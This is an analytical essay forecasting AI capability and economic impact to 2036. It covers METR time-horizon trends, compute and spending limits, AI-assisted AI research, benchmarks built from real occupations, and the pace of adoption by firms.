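The reasoning behind the two-part model still holds even though the fit failed. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several evenly spaced S-curves gives a product that grows roughly exponentially until the last curve levels off. A long record of exponential growth may therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, each arriving as the previous one fades. If so, extending the trend to 2036 assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming, and the smoothness of the past curve is weak evidence that they will.

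### Errors in the slope and errors in the level

Over ten years, mistakes in the horizons matter much less than mistakes in the doubling time. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where it is only an estimate. In a November 2026 re-analysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers as a group differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another. Accounting for the testers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

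An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope, because it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the 3.6-month rate it shifts the date of reaching any given horizon by about four months. A 10 percent error in the doubling time compounds, and by 2036 it changes the projected horizon by a factor of eight.

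If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled testers, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had the same worry but guessed it made little difference in practice.

### Whether progress has sped up

A forecaster who accepts the exponential still has to choose between the long-run rate and the recent one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the recent speed-up was real. It used four measures of capability: Epoch's own index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure it compared eight formulas, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity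 at a finite date. It fitted each formula to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a much better test than checking which curve fits the past best, since a flexible curve can do that and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. The most accurate formula for them used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely.

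WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. One explanation is that models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The exception still matters for economic forecasts because the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Much office work has no automatic check, and Epoch AI warns that such work may not have seen the same gains.

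The speed-up may also have been a one-time change. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up a second time. If each company gets one such boost from the same technique, a forecaster should not expect the rate of improvement to keep rising.

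The pace of progress could even fall back. Kokotajlo argued in December 2025 that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base, and would have to scale it more slowly once it made up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Eleven months later, METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

### What feeds the trend

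Fitted curves leave out the causes of the growth, which are expensive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, argues that compute is the main cause. Better algorithms matter mostly because they let developers use more compute, and models can now generate some of their own training data. The study examined whether each input could keep growing at its recent rate until 2030.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Expected by 2030 on trend |
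|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | About 1,000 times the level of leading models in 2025 |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Less human-written text, more images, video and AI-generated data |
| Computing capacity of installed AI chips | 2.3 times | Large jobs spread across several data centers |
| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1 times | Gigawatts for the largest models |

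Epoch AI found no compelling reason for any of these trends to stop before 2030. It considered the most likely causes of a slowdown to be a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power. The study does not cover the years from 2030 to 2036, when its numbers suggest the trends will be harder to sustain.

Compute for frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while the total stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of 2.3. This was possible because a frontier run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while in progress. If that share doubles every year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031, and training compute could then grow no faster than the chip stock. In practice the slowdown would come earlier, because companies also need chips to serve customers. Electricity is a less strict limit.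 The study expects AI's total electricity use to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year and to reach 1.2 percent of world demand by 2030. At that rate, it would reach about 20 percent of the 2030 world total by 2036.

Funding has so far exceeded what the study's forecast requires, so it has not yet become the bottleneck. The study assumed that the cluster of chips for training a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Figures that Fortune published in October 2026 imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, up from about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This spending is not directly comparable with the cluster's cost, because it also pays for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models.

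Spending could become a constraint soon after 2030. If capital spending kept growing by 80 percent a year, these four companies would be spending nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of today's world output, and more than all of today's world output by 2036. Ten more years of growth at recent rates would therefore depend increasingly on getting more out of each chip.

Algorithms and data have improved quickly enough to help extend the capability trend. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold, which means efficiency a little less than doubled each year. However, their models used less than a hundred-thousandth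 of the compute of a frontier model, so the gains at the frontier may have been quite different.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most capability measures depend on someone's choice of tasks. Pretraining loss avoids that problem. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If p(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is

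L = −(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N)]

A lower loss L means better prediction. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because the perplexity is e^L. For example, a model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous four years. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis, puts the speedup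 at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

ECI and METR's own capability index, which measure what the finished models can do, showed no matching jump and did not change direction in early 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR staff suggest in a research note that this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and using it well raises their scores on both indices. If so, progress in reasoning could have raised the indices while loss was nearly flat.

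OpenAI's earlier models fit this explanation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the gap in scores came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss record in response to OpenAI's, and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

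The steep part of OpenAI's line may be delayed progress. The anonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described that month's model in similar terms. If gw is right, the sensible rate to extend is the average over the whole period, about 0.04 a year, which is twice the old slope and about a quarter of the new one. The average seems the safer assumption until the faster decline has lasted longer than nine months. However, according to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

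### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect the trend to bend upwards is that AI helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project starts from METR's chart and estimates how long a time horizon AI would need to replace all the programmers on a leading AI project, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. It then accounts for the effect of AI progress on the speed of later progress. Better models write more of the code for experiments, so researchers can run more experiments. Some of these lead to more efficient training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model does more of the next round of work.

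Further increases in coding speed accelerate research less and less, because experiments also need chips and time to run. Suppose a typical experiment takes ten days, six to write the code and four to run it. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.6 days, so research speeds up by a factor of 2.2. Even instant coding would raise that only to 2.5.

To go further, AI has to choose better experiments, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. In the second stage of the group's model, AI catches up with the best human researchers in taste, and in the third it improves itself without them. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the group's median settings and no help from better coding or additional chips, progress does not accelerate, and each doubling of research speed takes 20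 percent longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations.

The group has pushed back its forecast, partly because of limits on compute. An earlier version of its model dated a milestone similar to the Automated Coder to January 2027, and the December 2025 version moved it to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from allowing for diminishing returns to research and from a smaller estimate of how much early AI helps. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and accounting for the compute that experiments need added about another.

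The choice of curve matters just as much. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if the horizon grows faster than exponentially, in 2030 if it grows exponentially with a four-month doubling time, and in 2034 if it grows exponentially at the long-run rate.

Evidence on how much AI currently speeds up AI progress is limited. Newsroom America reported that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist suspects that the faster progress at Anthropic is just the reasoning boost arriving a year late.

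In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts the doubling and considers what it implies for each step in the loop. He concludes that better models add more research labor than he had thought, and that a shortage of compute has not yet limited this extra labor. This rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but compute could still run short later, when AI does far more of the work. Some useful methods may also emerge only in very large training runs, which research on small models could not replace.

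AI models' research taste seems to lag well behind their coding ability. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when the loop would sustain itself with no additional chips or researchers. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, and it also has to do more work per chip. If only efficiency improves, progress waits for people to do the remaining tasks. With half of all tasks automated, his formula allows research output to rise at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labor. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. He summarizes the two conditions as rates of return:

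efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a lower λ means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. The parameter η is the rate at which AI technology raises output per chip, and μ is the rate at which it shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research task can make up for another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed one, so that each doubling of research effort produces more than enough progress to double it again.

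Using data from recent years, Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. His model covers the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments or training, whose supply could be a bottleneck.

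For a forecast to 2036, timing may matter as much as these odds. Growth in training compute probably has to slow in the early 2030s, which is also when the AI Futures Project expects fully automated coding. If automation comes first, AI could find better methods that make up for much of the missing compute. If compute growth slows first, automated researchers will be able to run fewer experiments, and the horizon could fall below even the seven-month trend.

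### What a trend leaves out

All of these curves extend progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that over a decade most of the economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, and that we can learn very little about those tasks from past trends. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be limited to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, but deep learning then removed that limit. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed AI's important abilities and left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

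Erdil would start from the human brain instead. He assumes it performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning, or a billion seconds, takes 10^24 operations. Frontier models passed that amount of training compute around 2023, so they still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one through a search that physics limits to at most 10^45 operations. Humanity has used perhaps 10^30 so far and might use a thousand times more by 2030. That would cover three of the fifteen powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20 percent chance of success if each is equally likely to be enough. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 percent, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

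The calculation is useful mainly as a reminder that large surprises are possible. Its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The AI Futures Project replies that quantitative trends have probably had a better record than intuition alone. It cites forecasts based on comparing growing computing power with the brain, such as Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. Those forecasts hold up well against what most of his contemporaries expected. Erdil cites the same prediction in favor of reasoning from first principles. Both interpretations are reasonable, since Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's power with the trend in computer chips. Kokotajlo says he faced a similar choice. He intuitively expected automated coding in less than five years, but he mostly deferred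 to the model's later date.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Erdil agrees that trends often predict the rate of progress well once AI has some minimal competence at a task. Trends are much worse at predicting which tasks AI will become minimally competent at next. In 2025 Epoch AI, which strongly favors extending trends, said that AI had shown little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. A year later, AI systems were proving such theorems. Robotics and long remote-work projects were in a similar position when Erdil wrote. The benchmarks were poor and AI's scores were very low, and extending those scores in a straight line could have put success decades away.

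## From test scores to paid work

Employers pay for finished jobs, and a model can pass a test of a task without being able to do the job the task came from. So although METR measures time horizons in hours of skilled labor, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an employer can stop paying for 27 hours of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

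### What tests leave out

Test designers favor tasks that a computer can grade. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that topics like mathematics and coding receive 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5 percent of American jobs.

A test task also has to contain everything needed to solve it. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send the usual quarterly report to the board. An experienced employee knows which report she means, who joined the board last month, and that the chair likes to hear bad news by phone first. A test designer would have to write this into the instructions, which would remove the hardest part of the job. METR (2026) acknowledges that its own tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

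Even in programming, where AI is strongest, stricter grading lowers the scores. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to test these abilities. It grades a model's code by whether a project's maintainers could accept it, and code that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

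Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on an earlier version of the test with smaller tasks and looser standards. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5 percent to 26.3 percent. The gap between the two models grew from 7 percentage points to 19, so models with similar scores on an easier test can differ a lot in how useful they are at work.

### Twenty steps and one mistake

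Paid work often consists of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of a job's n steps succeeds with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps and 95 percent success per step, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

The picture changes if the agent can notice its mistakes and repair them. Let c be the share of mistakes that it catches and fixes. The success rate per step becomes

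1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

| Mistakes caught and fixed | Success per step | Success on the 20-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99% |

AI agents may have become useful in programming first partly because mistakes in code are easier to detect. A faulty program often crashes and produces an error message that the agent can read and act on, whereas nothing alerts the agent to a wrong figure in a market report.

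In practice, however, a model's mistakes are not independent. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, a model's 80 percent time horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. In METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, it was about a fourteenth. This suggests that the model consistently fails at certain kinds of task, including some short ones, rather than failing at random. Running the agent again won't help with those tasks, but an employer who learns to identify them can give them to a person.

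Whether an unreliable agent saves any labor depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person would need T hours for a job and k hours to check the agent's attempt, and has to start again from scratch if the attempt is bad. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the job takes an average of

k + (1 − s)T

hours of human time. The agent therefore saves time only if s is greater than k/T. For a five-hour job that takes one hour to check, the break-even success rate is 20 percent. At 36 percent success the job takes 4.2 hours of human time, and at 82 percent it takes 1.9. But if checking takes four hours, perhaps because a lawyer has to read all the cases again, an agent that succeeds three times out of four wastes time.

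The formula assumes that the checker catches every mistake. Where a missed mistake would do serious harm, employers need an agent that is right at least 99 percent of the time, and few benchmarks can show whether an agent is that reliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each task length, almost all of them free of faults.

### Tests built from real occupations

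Several research groups have tried to close the gap by building tests from paid work. The best-known is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations. According to Wan and colleagues, the designers took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of American GDP and chose the knowledge-work occupations with the largest total pay in each. Professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare the model's document with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

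In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These scores are high, but the model gets full instructions and all the reference files at the start, so the test leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants. The scores also don't separate documents that were slightly worse than the expert's from unusable ones, and GPT-5.4's other 17 percent may include both.

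The Remote Labor Index, a test built from complete freelance projects, gave very different results from GDPval. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations and video games, and took freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) report in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* that the best agents in 2025 could complete fewer than 3 percent of the projects. They attribute the difference between the two tests' results partly to the custom tasks that each test uses.

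Task length probably explains some of the difference too. GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The best models of late 2025 had time horizons of roughly four to five hours on software, so one would expect them to fail most 29-hour projects, especially those involving video and 3D design. Time horizons have since grown about fivefold, so the 3 percent figure is probably too low for today's agents.

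GDPval covers less than 5 percent of American occupations. To cover all of them, Wan and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of work, which divides 1,016 occupations into 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. They searched 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots for real examples of each activity, but found enough for only 143 activities, about 7 percent. For the rest, they had a language model write requests in the role of a worker.

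Wan and colleagues ran 226 of the resulting benchmarks on ten models. Another model judged whether each answer was better than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The ten included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were far from the frontier by the time the study appeared in July 2026. The questions cost under $1,000 to produce, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval's, though the researchers consider GDPval's questions better.

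Beating o3-mini does not show that an answer is good enough to use, so the study also estimates task exposure. It simulates a worker doing a task with a chatbot, lists the steps, and estimates how long each takes with and without help. In 47 percent of occupations, the chatbot could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks. People so far make little use of Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted time savings.

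These savings are a model's predictions about how useful models are, since nobody timed real workers. The study may understate what AI can do now, because it considers chatbots rather than agents. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles it found were privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot cannot access. Employers could remove some of these obstacles without a better model.

Somerstep and colleagues tested an agent instead of a chatbot. For their Open Source Economic Index, they first matched public ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks to see which occupations use AI. They then generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine of the occupations that appeared often. In each scenario, the agent had to use software tools in the right order, for example to look up a record and then send a message about it. The agent ran on Kimi-k2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

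The agent scored an average of 4.08 out of 5 for following the right overall procedure, but it made only about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly. It usually chose the right steps but got details wrong, such as which tool to use or what to enter. Help from a simulated user improved the overall procedure but made the details worse. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the tools and the user, so the results may partly reflect its quirks, but errors of detail still compound over a 20-step job.

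### What agents finish inside an AI company

Records of actual use avoid the problem of unrealistic tasks, and OpenAI has published some about its own researchers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task in coding-agent sessions and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates had generally risen since January. However, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and the success rates exclude sessions with unclear outcomes.

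In November OpenAI published figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them as follows.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling the success rate can much more than double the labor saved. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to check, the formula above gives a saving of 11 minutes at a 23 percent success rate and 53 minutes at 46 percent.

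The rise could reflect better agents, but it could also reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If agents' success rates stayed fixed at 80 percent for monitoring and 20 percent for coding, and monitoring grew from 5 to 43 percent of delegated tasks with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent.

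The choice of tasks can also hide progress, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's September report contains signs of both effects. Researchers were using agents much more for monitoring and were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI cautions that the November figures do not isolate changes in capability.

For the same reason, agents that finish 46 percent of delegated tasks are not doing 46 percent of the research. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". Researchers evidently still found the agents useful. In October the median researcher used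 $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access.

Anthropic's measure comes closer to a share of all work, because it weights tasks by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's staff are also probably among the most skilled users of AI, so the share is probably lower at other employers.

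### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

The writer Ramez Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) thinks these workplace records discredit the famous AI charts. He converts models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons at 80 percent success and compares these with the horizons recorded inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

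The gap is wider for frontier models. Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80 percent reliability only on real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. His explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark the answers, while real work is messy.

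Naam records three objections: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The objection about ECI has some merit. Naam's converted horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success is about the same as the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for the best public models at 50 percent. A model's 80 percent horizon is normally several times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so the conversion probably accounts for much of the factor of 133.

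Impossible tasks could matter even more. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, an agent must complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80 percent, so its 80 percent horizon is zero. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, which employers can't do with real work.

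The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle, because the company has not published comparable records. Naam calls this irresponsible.

OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check on the whole argument. The table below shows METR's curve fitted to them, using one task length near the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's records | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
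|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

There are only two points per date, the 80 percent figures extrapolate far below the two-hour minimum, and the mix of tasks changed. Even so, the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It also suggests why people can look at the same company and disagree, since the workplace horizon barely moved at 80 percent success but doubled about every five months at 50 percent, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

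At 50 percent success, the workplace horizon is also about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If it kept doubling every five months, it would reach 27 hours about a year and a half later, a lag that matters little to a forecast for 2036. The slow growth at 80 percent success matters much more, because many buyers can't use an agent that succeeds only half the time.

### Work that calls for judgment

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer designs may be competent but not needed. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

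Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which experts and models score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and if the trend since 2023 continues, the models would match the experts in the first half of 2028.

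Todd also gives an example from law that is closer to paid work. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could complete none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 percent. Todd acknowledges that a few skills, such as creative writing and choosing good research problems, may be improving more slowly than average.

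His examples are good evidence that AI also improves at tasks that can't be checked automatically. They are weaker evidence of how far AI lags on those tasks, because each example is a task that someone found a way to score. Nobody has a benchmark for keeping a difficult client or knowing when to abandon a project. Such skills are also hard to train, because a developer who must wait a year to learn whether a decision was good gets very few training examples.

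### Physical work

A large part of paid work requires somebody to be physically present. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. Language models can also save time in the other 63 percent, for example when nurses write notes or electricians prepare quotes, but they can't change a dressing or wire a house.

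Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so machines can do at least some physical jobs from start to finish. But robots spread more slowly than software because manufacturers have to build each one. Suppose that manufacturers built 50,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, and that each robot did one person's work. They would take more than eight years to build 16 million robots, enough to do the work of about a tenth of the American workforce. A forecast to 2036 that includes much automation of physical work depends on capable robots arriving soon.

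Mistakes are also harder to repair in the physical world. A coding agent can undo a bad change and try again, which raises c in the 20-step example, but a robot that drops a plate cannot. Robots may therefore need much higher reliability per step before they are worth using.

### How much is within reach

The share of work within AI's reach depends on whether AI has to speed up a task or finish it unaided.

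If, as Wan and colleagues report, a chatbot can save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of occupations, it can do so for at least 23 percent of tasks in the average occupation. The true figure could be much higher, since the other occupations also have some suitable tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model on its own could substantially speed up about 15 percent of American workers' tasks. The two studies used different methods, so the rise from 15 percent to at least 23 percent only roughly indicates the growth over three years.

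No test measures how much work agents can finish unaided across the whole economy, but we can estimate a crude range. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages. If agents could finish 16 percent of that work, as in the legal benchmark, they could do about 7 percent of all work, measured by pay. If they could finish 46 percent of it, as with OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, that share would be 21 percent. The upper figure is probably too high, because OpenAI's researchers pick the tasks and much of their work is programming. About a tenth seems a reasonable guess for late 2026, including work that someone still has to check.

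That share has been growing much faster than the share AI can speed up. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled it on tasks of four to eight hours, though part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. These growth rates cannot last long, because a success rate of 46 percent can double only once more. Further growth has to come from longer tasks and from occupations in which agents now complete almost no tasks.

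## How fast firms and institutions adopt

Employers use AI for much less work than it could do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for their jobs. Most of them use it for only a small part of the day. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* estimates that people used it in 6.3 percent of working hours. A forecaster therefore has to project both the number of users and the amount of work they give to AI, and the second has much more room to grow.

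### The diffusion curve

Economists usually describe diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, with the same logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. It suits adoption better, because adoption certainly has a ceiling: no more than 100 percent of firms can use AI. If A(t) is the share using a technology at date t, then

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

where K is again the ceiling, m the midpoint and g the speed. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/g years.

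The table below fits this curve to two observations of each trend. According to Census Bureau figures cited in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3 percent of American firms used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent did around the start of October 2026. The share of working hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

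| Measure | Assumed ceiling | Midpoint | Result in late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 50% | Late 2026 | 50% |
| Firms using AI | 80% | Spring 2028 | 79% |
| Firms using AI | 100% | Late 2028 | 98% |
| Working hours assisted | 20% | Mid-2028 | 19% |
| Working hours assisted | 50% | Mid-2032 | 40% |
| Working hours assisted | 100% | Spring 2035 | 62% |

All three curves for firms match the data exactly, so we can't determine from the data which ceiling is right. The midpoint hardly matters for firms, because ten years is long enough to come close to any of these ceilings, but it matters a great deal for working hours. In the last row, a midpoint five years later at the same speed would cut the 2036 result from 62 percent to 26 percent.

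### First use and deep use

Early adoption of generative AI has been faster than that of most earlier technologies. The figures below come mainly from official statistics and long-running surveys. They measure different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| Technology | Launch | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 1882 | 5% of US factory power in 1899 | About half in 1919 |
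| Personal computers | 1981 | 25% of US workers used a computer at work in 1984 | 47% in 1993 |
| The web | 1991 | 14% of US adults online in 1995 | About half in 2000 |
| Cloud services | 2006 | 19% of EU firms in 2014 | 45% in 2023 |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 33% of US workers in August 2024 | 45% in May 2026 |

Factories began using electricity long before they reorganized their work around it. The economist Paul David described how factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. This saved some coal, but the big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory to suit the work instead of the shaft. Computers followed a similar course. Nearly half of American workers used one by 1993, but productivity growth did not pick up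 until about 1995.

AI Frontiers gives 40 years as the time it took to integrate electricity into the economy and 20 years for computers. In the last row of the first table, deep use of AI takes about 15 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If the AI Frontiers figures measure the same climb, deep use of AI is spreading only modestly faster than deep use of computers did.

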